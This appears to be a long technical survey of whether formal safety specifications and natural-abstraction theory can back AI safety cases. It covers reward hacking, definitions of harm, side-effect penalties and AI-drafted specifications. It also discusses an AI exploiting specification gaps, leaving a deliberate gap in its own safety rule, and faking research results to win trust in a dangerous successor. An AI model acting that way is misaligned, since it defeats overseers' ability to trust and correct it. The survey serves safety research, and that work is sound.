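Requiring everything the assistant asserts to be true is an obvious first draft of a rule against deception, but it allows some misleading replies and forbids honest mistakes. Suppose last night's backup ran but saved only corrupted files. If the user asks whether the files are safe, the rule allows the assistant to reply, "The backup finished at 2 a.m.," because that is true. Yet the assistant would break the rule if it made an honest mistake about a train time.

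A second draft looks at beliefs instead of sentences. Let $P_A(p)$ be the probability that the assistant gives to a claim $p$, and $P_U(p \mid m)$ the probability that the user gives to it after reading message $m$. For every claim,

$$P_A(p) < 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; P_U(p \mid m) \le P_U(p \mid \text{silence})$$

In words, the draft rule is that the assistant must never make the user more confident of something it considers almost certainly false. This allows the honest mistake and forbids the reply about the backup. But it also allows the assistant to answer "Okay" when a user who is already sure that the files are safe announces a plan to wipe the old laptop, since the user's confidence doesn't rise. The rule also forbids some honest answers. An assistant that carefully explains a scan, including how often it misses tumours, breaks the rule if an anxious user comes away slightly more confident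 that the scan is infallible.

A third draft replaces silence with the best honest answer available, $m^*$:

$$P_A(p) < 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; P_U(p \mid m) \le P_U(p \mid m^*)$$

The answer "Okay" now fails, because the best answer would have mentioned the corrupted files. The explanation of the scan passes if no honest answer would have left the user less confused. But the assistant can still reassure the user if it avoids reading the backup log and so never becomes 95% sure that the files are corrupted. And if the user wrongly guesses another customer's diagnosis, the rule forbids the assistant to stay silent about it.

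More patches would help, but the formula also contains terms that nobody can yet fill in. Someone has to define what a network believes, predict what this user will believe after each possible message, and rank the honest answers. Someone also has to list the claims that matter, because an assistant asked for a recipe shouldn't have to correct the user's views on history. (Whether the network's concepts match the words of the rule is a further problem.)

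Dalrymple and colleagues encounter the same problem with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about many parts of the world, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the AI believes is harmful avoids this, but requires extracting the AI's beliefs from a black box.

### What optimization does to a near miss

An approximate rule might be good enough if small errors in the rule caused only small errors in behaviour. The theory of reward hacking gives reasons to doubt that. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the expected score on one and lowers it on the other:

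$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally seems safe, because the robot can raise its score only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and the most it can lose in exchange is the kitchen.

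This safety disappears if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it instead ignores the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, the proxy rises to 0.6 and the true reward falls to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If policies can vary continuously, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, so policies with equal expected reward lie on flat surfaces. Unless the surfaces for the two reward functions are parallel, some small change in policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The result still holds when the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

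With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem. It also proves a similar impossibility result for errors in world models, and finds no exception there for finite lists.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour, and the loss may be tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore counts optimizing a proxy as hacking only if it leaves the agent worse, by the true reward, than an ordinary starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a theorem that rules out hacking in this sense for rewards repaired by its method. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a very capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical number of bits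 about the true objective. With a less informative proxy, an agent can still do better than today's baseline if its capabilities are limited enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, which gives specifications an advantage over rewards because the system gains nothing by going beyond them. Under the voltage rule, for example, 230 volts is no better than 220. But the AI still optimizes its task, so it may exploit errors in the specification's boundary, as it may with errors in a guardrail or a world model.

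### Prohibitions on measurable quantities

The most reliable specifications require a measurable quantity to stay within a range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, and that AI chips stop working outside a certain area or after a certain time. It often helps to write the rule for the whole system. For example, a rule that a car must not touch anyone avoids the need to define correct pedestrian recognition for every image, which nobody can do.

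Choosing the quantity can be hard even for gross physical harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion of economic damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. A New York law they consulted sets its threshold at 50 people killed or severely injured. An accident that killed 80 people and did little other damage would count as a catastrophe under the law but not as severe harm under the reviewers' definition.

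### Harm as a causal notion

A more ambitious approach is to define harm itself. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, yet doctors prefer treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

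To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment:

$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big]$$

If survival is worth 1, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, since half of the people it kills would have recovered without it.

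They then prove that objectives based only on what happens are unsafe in general. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the agent needlessly harmful, even if it retrains after the change. The only substantial condition is that the user cares about outcomes as well as about which action the agent takes. The theorem doesn't imply that these changes are likely, but a penalty on risk, for example, can't replace a definition of harm. In one of their examples, an assistant whose objective penalizes variance would rather shrink or cancel a client's investment than make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10.

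The definition has been useful in narrow settings. In a model of dosing for the drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that narrows down an expert's options. Such software causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with it. The paper's method keeps the average harm below a limit that the user sets.

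For open-ended work, the main difficulty is the causal model. If a trial found that 80% of patients survived with a treatment and 50% survived without it, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The specification must therefore include how the treatment works as well as the survival rates.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing. An action harms someone if

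1. the person ends up below the default level, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default explains why keeping golf clubs you thought of giving a friend doesn't harm the friend. It also explains why withholding a tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

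Their central example is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence and Bob is slightly injured. If the model contains only the options of hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob wants to add a third option, alerting him, and claims that he could have swerved to safety. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the definition shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree. For verification, however, somebody has to settle the disagreement before the car drives.

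Each group has found cases that the other's definition handles badly. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition attributes harm to harmless actions and is intractable for all but simple causal models. Beckers and colleagues accept that it is intractable in general but expect practical models to be small. Small models are plausible for one car and one fence, but much less so for an assistant with millions of users.

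### Penalties for side effects

Designers could also avoid defining harm and simply discourage the AI from changing things. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a penalty based on $n$ other goals that the agent might have had. If $V_i$ is how well it could still achieve goal $i$, the agent maximizes

$$R(a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V_i(\text{after } a) - V_i(\text{after doing nothing})\big|$$

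The low-impact objective in Nayebi's corrigible agent is of this kind. Its $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Suppose a robot can earn 2 extra points by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase, and 1 of 20 other goals needs the vase. Breaking it lowers $V_i$ for that goal from 1 to 0. The penalty is $\lambda/20$, so the robot breaks the vase unless $\lambda$ is above 40. But with $\lambda$ above 40, a harmless job that shifts every $V_i$ by 0.05 also incurs a penalty of more than 2 points, and the robot may refuse to do it.

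Victoria Krakovna and colleagues showed, for a related penalty, that the comparison with "doing nothing" also causes problems. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop people from changing anything. If it instead compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but it misses delayed damage unless the agent also predicts the consequences of each step.

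Such penalties do little about deception. A false sentence on a screen changes almost nothing about what the agent could do next.

### Rules learned from people or drafted by AI

People often recognise a bad case more easily than they can write a rule against it, so a system might learn the rule from their choices. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data can't determine a unique reward function, however much there is. For example, a driver who always takes the motorway may value speed or dislike junctions, and both explanations predict the same route until the motorway closes. The learned reward function also depends heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences.

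Language models can instead draft a formal rule from a written requirement, and researchers have measured how well this works for programs and mathematics. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave models 581 programming problems and asked for formal specifications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and other frontier models got between 51% and 58%. Models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve. An AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications.

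Suppose a safety specification had ten clauses, each as hard as one of these problems, and errors in the clauses were independent. The best model would get all ten right about 8% of the time. Now suppose developers discarded every draft clause that such a judge rejected, and the judge never rejected a good one. About 7% of the accepted clauses would still be wrong, so about half of the ten-clause specifications would contain an error. Newer models would probably do better.

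A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't reveal errors in the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and specification in the programming language Dafny, and all 182 pass verification. Experts can overlook the same flaw. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", although an empty list satisfied it too.

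The best checks interpret the specification before comparing it with the requirement. In claimcheck, one model translates the formal specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the two English texts. On the Dafny pairs, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful pairs. It missed more mismatches when the first model could see the requirement. With the strongest judge, though, a version of the method did about as well as a single well-informed prompt.

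Another check is to ask people about concrete cases. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, look for an input on which two plausible translations disagree and ask the user which result is right. Together with automatic filters, this raised the share of correct translations from 75% to 91.6% for a small model on one dataset. In that experiment, a program that always answered correctly stood in for the user. Lahiri reports a test with real people, in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time when a tool asked them about ambiguous cases, up from 40%.

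This approach could improve the rule about deception, since most people could say at once that "Okay" was the wrong reply to the user with the corrupted backup. But none of these studies tested it on safety rules. Their tasks had known correct answers, but in practice, Lahiri notes, only the user can say whether a specification is right. A model that drafts its own safety rule might also leave a gap on purpose.

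### Pointing at the user's goals

An indirect specification directs the AI to work out who its user is and what that person wants, rather than listing harms to avoid. Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) is an attempt to express this mathematically.

Most learning theory describes the world through the agent's own observations, which leaves no definite place for a user. PreDCA therefore builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, including which computations are running in it. The user is one of these computations, and so is the AI. The AI then proceeds in three steps:

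1. It looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from running. Its developers qualify, because they could have left it switched off.
2. It works out which precursor is the user, since other processes, such as evolution, might also qualify.
3. It infers the user's goals from the user's behaviour and helps to achieve them.

For the last step, each possible goal $U$ gets a weight of

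$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U)}$$

where $K(U)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Suppose only 1 random policy in 1,024 would serve goal A as well as the user's behaviour does, and A takes 5 bits to describe. Its weight is $2^{-5} \times 1{,}024 = 32$. Goal B takes only 3 bits, but half of all policies would serve it as well, so its weight is $2^{-3} \times 2 = 0.25$. The artificial goal of doing exactly what the user did fits perfectly but takes at least 10 bits, so its weight is at most 1.

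The AI's goals are the ones the user had before the AI started, so the AI gains nothing by changing the user's mind later. However, no program can compute $K(U)$ in general. People also don't behave like consistent maximizers, so the formula may treat their mistakes as goals. Nobody has a reliable test for the second step. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also can't express a wish that some computation should not run, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent suffering in simulated minds.

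Winer, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more modest version in which the AI would keep users safe, help them learn about the world and leave the hard questions to their future selves. The AI would have to make the world better by the user's eventual judgement without influencing that judgement. This brings back the problem of deception, which Winer considers a real technical problem. ARC has spent very little time on it recently, and Winer expects that ARC won't be able to test solutions for years.

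### Whether a few prohibitions are enough

Some researchers would instead forbid only a few plainly catastrophic outcomes. Many catastrophes need physical means, such as a pathogen, a weapon or control of a power grid, and a gatekeeper could apply a short rule to each. The rules only have to mark some states as unacceptable, without capturing what people value, and people who disagree about almost everything else can agree on them.

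This is convincing for an AI whose outputs all pass through such a place. It is much weaker for the research agent in the debate sketch. That agent could obey every prohibition, including those on sending anything out of its datacentre and exceeding its computing budget, and still hand over a paper with faked results that leads its developer to trust a dangerous successor. Because this harm depends on people believing the paper, a rule against it would have to cover deception, and the drafts above are nowhere near sufficient for that.

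Coarse prohibitions are therefore worth having for every system, but for open-ended work they would leave out the harms that matter most.

### The four questions

The premise would be that the written specification forbids every outcome of a stated kind that the people responsible would consider unacceptable.

It assumes that those people can agree on the defaults and thresholds, that the world model contains every quantity in the rule, and that the rule stays accurate in the unusual situations an optimizing system will seek out.

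Developers could check a formal rule by translating it back into ordinary language, searching for trivial ways to satisfy it, and asking people about cases where two versions of it disagree. These checks find errors but can't show that none remain. For physical limits such as voltage, engineers can come close to certainty within a few years. Rules about deception or harm in general have no similar test, because nobody has the correct answer to check them against.

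If a specification names particular harms, a proof could rule them out. To cover harms nobody thought to name, the specification would have to be so broad that it also blocked much of the useful work.

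## Natural abstractions as a guarantee that AI concepts match human ones

A rule such as "never deceive the user" works only if the system that enforces it has the same concept of deception as the people who wrote it. Monitors have the same problem. If researchers connect an alarm to a pattern of network activity that appears when the model lies, their safety case depends on that pattern representing what people mean by "lie" rather than a similar concept, such as "says something a grader would mark wrong".

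*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out a hypothesis that would make it normal for AI concepts to match human ones. Under this natural abstraction hypothesis, only a small summary of what is going on in most physical systems matters far away, and a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries. For example, a turning gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but their individual paths don't affect anything across the room. Things there depend on how fast the gear turns, so anyone who needs to predict the machine will end up tracking its speed.

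A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that good summaries might be useful without being unique. Alignment becomes much easier only if they are unique, because otherwise we can't expect an AI to use the same ones we do. The existence of competing schools of thought in science suggests that one phenomenon can have several good descriptions. In later work, Wentworth tries to identify when there is just one.

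### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the current version of the theory. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world. A latent $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

**Mediation.** Once you know $\Lambda$, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

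$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

In the approximate version, each part may still reveal a little about the other, up to $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits.

**Redundancy.** You can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

In the approximate version, each part may leave some uncertainty about $\Lambda$, up to $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits.

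Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions for two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium. You can measure it from either chunk, and once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no information about the other. Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and the parts are otherwise independent.

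### The bias of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, and you flip it 1,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the rest. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once you know it. It doesn't quite satisfy redundancy, because either half typically determines the bias only to within about two percentage points.

A coarser variable does better on redundancy. Let $\Lambda$ be the side that came up more often in the first half. The same side almost always comes up more often in the second half, unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, knowing the second half leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$. For two batches of 1,000 flips, Wentworth and Lorell calculate 0.058 bits.

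But this variable is a poor mediator. If you know only that the coin favours heads, its bias could be 55% or 95%, and the first half of the flips would still contain about 2.5 bits of information about the second. Rounding the bias more finely reduces this error, but the two halves then give different rounded values more often, so even a coin has no exact natural latent.

### Why natural latents translate

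Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents. The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the two parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. The exact case has a short proof:

1. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and let $R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ be redundant.
2. Fix a value of $\Lambda$. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
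3. But these two quantities are always equal. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant.
4. So each value of $\Lambda$ allows only one value of $R$, which means that $R$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the mediator leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable. For the two batches of 1,000 flips, this bound is about 0.12 bits.

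Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Bob's latent has to mediate, because it has to explain how the two parts are connected. By the theorem, it determines Alice's latent. Alice can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

No weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee that Bob's latent determines it. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

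In a safety case, Alice would be the people who wrote the rule and Bob would be the AI. The theorem would then show that the human concept is recoverable from the AI's latents, under these assumptions:

- People and the AI give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Both divide the world into the same two parts.
- The AI's latents explain the whole connection between the parts.
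- The human concept is a natural latent over those parts.

The first assumption is the hardest to accept, since developers want powerful AI largely because it predicts things that people can't. But the AI and people need to agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the AI may know far more about everything else.

### When predictions differ slightly

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, from June 2024, shows that agents who nearly agree can have substantially different latents. For example, suppose two archives each hold a random file of 1,000 bits. Alice thinks the files are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he gives a 1% chance that one is a copy of the other. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most about one percentage point.

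Alice needs no latent, because in her model the files are independent. Bob needs one that records whether the files are copies and, if so, what they contain. This latent carries about 10 bits on average and is very nearly natural, since either file alone leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Alice's model has nothing that corresponds to it. This is worrying for safety because people and an AI could agree about almost everything and still disagree about the rare case that people most want a word for.

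Wentworth and Lorell's earlier papers used stochastic natural latents. For these, redundancy requires only that, once you have seen one part, the other adds little information about $\Lambda$. The coin's bias comes fairly close to this, as the second half of the flips adds only about half a bit. In their post about *Natural Latents*, they call an earlier paper "mediocre", mainly because stochastic latents give weaker guarantees. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves that the deterministic kind defined above is approximately unique.

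They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors exists too, and offered a reward for a proof in *$500 Bounty Problem*. After working on the problem for most of four months, they posted their own proof in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step was wrong and they couldn't repair it, but about a year later they added a new proof. Researchers who find a stochastic natural latent can therefore infer that a deterministic one, which is the stricter kind, also exists.

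Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has one to ten full-time researchers. It also lists related theories, including Sam Eisenstat's work on condensation, a theory of concepts. In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes testing the mathematics on ordinary physical systems and expects to keep working on foundations until very late, even if powerful AI arrives soon.

### The 2023 review

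In a 2023 review of the programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated the claim that different minds learn similar concepts from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those concepts. They thought the first claim was important and partly supported by evidence, but that the theorems had little bearing on it. Only some of their criticisms still apply.

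One complaint was that the theorems described infinite limits, such as information that survives over unlimited distances, although useful concepts apply only within a limited range. For example, a gear's speed matters in the same room but not in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and the 2025 theorems apply to finite systems with explicit error terms.

The choice of variables remains a problem because it can change which information is redundant. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share redundant information, because either one tells you the side. A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the redundancy may then disappear. Wentworth replied that physics favours variables that describe local patches of space. Jenner was sceptical, since physicists often use the centre of mass for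 large numbers of particles. Wentworth's reply seems to work better for gears than for concepts like consent or honesty, which have no obvious location.

The reviewers also noted that information theory doesn't account for how hard a translation is to compute. A scrambled copy of a message contains all the information in the original, but may be useless to anyone who can't unscramble it. Likewise, the 2025 theorem can guarantee that a human concept is a function of the AI's latents even if nobody could ever compute that function.

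Finally, they found it worrying that the programme had produced no major experiments after more than three years, although its founder, Wentworth, regarded the hypothesis as mostly empirical. Wentworth had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks, and replied that he aimed to find the right answers quickly rather than produce a defensible proof. That may be sensible for early research, but a safety case needs a defensible proof.

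### Whether networks share representations

Other researchers have tested convergence directly, mostly without using natural latents. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among the 78 vision models it compared, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weak ones did.

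Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images that the vision model represented as most similar to its image and the ten captions that the language model represented as most similar to its caption, then measured how many of these neighbours matched. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

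The theoretical argument assumes an idealised world where every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, identifies the underlying event exactly. In that world, certain learners represent two events as similar to the extent that the events occur together more often than chance, whether they learn from pictures or sentences. Real captions leave out a lot, so the argument doesn't apply to them exactly, though longer captions did improve the match between image and text representations.

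*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), one of several re-examinations of the evidence that year, found that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. Wider layers inflate some similarity measures, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. The paper estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the captions, then corrected for it. On one standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap in neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More able language models therefore matched vision models better on which items were close to each other, but not on how close those items were.

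Even this agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model overlap with its ten nearest in a language model. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to choose from to 0.008 with 15 million. When there are many pictures of cars, a vision model may match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches it to a caption about the same make. The overlap fell much less between two vision models or two language models. It was also stable between vision and language when the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Detailed captions improved agreement only up to a point, and on reasoning benchmarks the newest language models no longer followed the earlier trend towards closer agreement with vision.

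*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that convergence is not just local. The paper links all the items in each model into a single network of shortest connections and finds that better models share more of these links. But the trend fades as the comparison requires closer agreement on the links' lengths.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the disagreement to how strict the tests are. They found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were between nearest neighbours, so the global measure used by You and colleagues mostly repeats a local one. They also say part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found occurs because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. The correction for chance may also have hidden real global convergence, so whether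 the models converge globally remains open.

These studies are good evidence that networks learn much of the same coarse structure, but a safety case usually needs finer distinctions. A monitor may match human judgments about whether a conversation concerns money but not about whether a salesman's omission was tactful or deceptive.

Similarity between models also doesn't show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that apparent convergence may come from correlations that have nothing to do with a shared reality. Two models trained on the same internet data could learn the same mistake. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation for it.

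There is less direct evidence that AI systems share concepts with people. Huh and colleagues cite work in which vision models judged the similarity of images much as people do, and show that language models arrange colours roughly as people perceive them. Wentworth and Lorell argue that children must already have a short list of candidate meanings for new words, because they learn them from a handful of examples. This suggests that people share concepts with each other, but people also share a kind of brain, which AI systems don't. As evidence against convergence, the 2023 review cites small networks that learned different representations of the same algebra tasks, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

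### Concepts that may not be natural

Human values might not be natural abstractions even if the hypothesis is broadly true. Wentworth once put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but he was less sure about values themselves. For example, an AI might well have our concept of a child but no concept that matches our idea of a good childhood.

Deception is a hard case for the formal definition. The assistant in the earlier example hides a corrupted backup by saying, truthfully, that the backup finished at 2 a.m. Let $X_1$ be its message and $X_2$ the log it has read. The deception can't be inferred from either one alone, because it lies in the relation between them. A variable that marks the deception therefore fails the redundancy condition for this split. A reader of the 2023 review raised a similar problem about the number three, which you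 can't infer from any single object in a group of three.

Splitting the data by conversation instead might help. A model that is often deceptive may show signs of it in many conversations, so a general tendency to deceive could be a natural latent even if a single deception is not. This would be useful for deciding whether to trust a model, but less useful for an alarm that has to catch the first lie.

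### Matches that fail under pressure

Suppose an internal variable and a human concept each have two possible values, yes and no. If the uncertainty between them is 0.12 bits, as in the bound for the coin, they could differ in about 1.6% of cases. Even at 0.0015 bits, they could differ once in 10,000. That would be an excellent match for describing ordinary conversations, but the theorem limits only the average mismatch under the distribution that both sides agree on. An AI may seek out the cases where the two differ, as it may with errors in a guardrail.

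A superhuman system may also have better concepts than ours. Wentworth and Lorell have a good answer for some cases. General relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but Newton's concepts still work where his predictions were right. Similarly, if people already predict $X_1$ and $X_2$ correctly with a natural latent, a better theory that explains the connection between them must still determine that latent, so the human concept remains as a coarse part of a richer one.

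This answer depends on people's predictions being right. If the AI knows that an apparently harmless treatment causes damage decades later, its predictions differ from ours, and our concept of harm may have no exact counterpart in its model. Critics add that reducing one theory to another can involve choices about what to ignore. Developers would then have to decide, without help from the theorem, whether the AI's concept is an improvement on ours or a different concept.

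Nobody has a method for finding the natural latents in a large network. Researchers could instead look for a promising internal signal by any means and then test it for mediation and redundancy, without searching for every natural latent. They would still need to choose $X_1$ and $X_2$ and measure entropies for inputs as complicated as whole conversations. For rare concepts such as sabotage, they might have very few real examples.

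### The four questions

The safety argument's premise would be that a specific variable inside the AI carries the same information as a specific human concept, to within a stated number of bits, for inputs from a stated distribution.

The guarantee assumes that both variables are natural latents over the same parts of the world, that people and the AI make the same predictions about those parts, and that somebody can compute the translation.

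For a simple physical quantity, such as temperature or the position of a robot's arm, engineers could measure both conditions and compare the variable with an instrument's reading. For deception or harm, they could compare the variable with people's judgements in many varied cases, including cases that an adversary chose. These comparisons are tests, so they could miss rare failures. The theorem would add a reason to expect agreement in untested cases, but only where its assumptions hold.

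This premise would not rule out any harmful behaviour by itself, since an AI can understand exactly what people mean by "harm" and cause it anyway. It would support other premises by ruling out one way they could fail, where a monitor or specification works as designed but tracks the wrong thing.

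## Whether AI that proves theorems can supply the missing theory

Proving theorems, at least, is now faster than people usually assume when they doubt that alignment theory will arrive in time. They have in mind research at the speed of Wentworth and Lorell, who needed more than a year to prove a single conjecture about natural latents.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Volunteers needed only a day to confirm it was correct, according to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

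In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 open problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean.

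Translating existing mathematics into Lean has become much easier too. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) reports that translating a 145-page research paper took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of Lean.

### Proofs, definitions and facts

How much this helps alignment theory depends on what is missing.

**Some gaps are precise statements that need a proof.** One is the conjecture by Wu and colleagues about how fast the error of cumulant propagation grows with a random network's depth. With a proof, ARC would know how deep a random network its method can handle. Others are fast learning algorithms for more of Kosoy's problems and a neutrality theorem that still holds when an agent meets the theorem's conditions imperfectly. AI that proves theorems should make this work much faster.

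**Others are definitions that nobody has found.** Harms wants an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible, but has withdrawn the formula for that goal and has no replacement. Without one, there is no theorem about such an agent to prove. ARC likewise lacks a definition of "mechanistic", and nobody has one for "deception". AI can help by looking for flaws in proposed definitions. A toy problem was enough to expose the flaw in Harms's formula. An AI system could work out the best policy under a proposed formula in thousands of toy problems and report any in which the agent does something terrible. People can check each failure, but a formula that passes every test may still be wrong.

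**The rest are facts about real networks or the world.** Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have already proved their bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor. They lack evidence that the bound is small for an actual training process, and a more elegant proof of the same theorem would not provide it. Similarly, no theorem can establish how hard a car brakes on ice.

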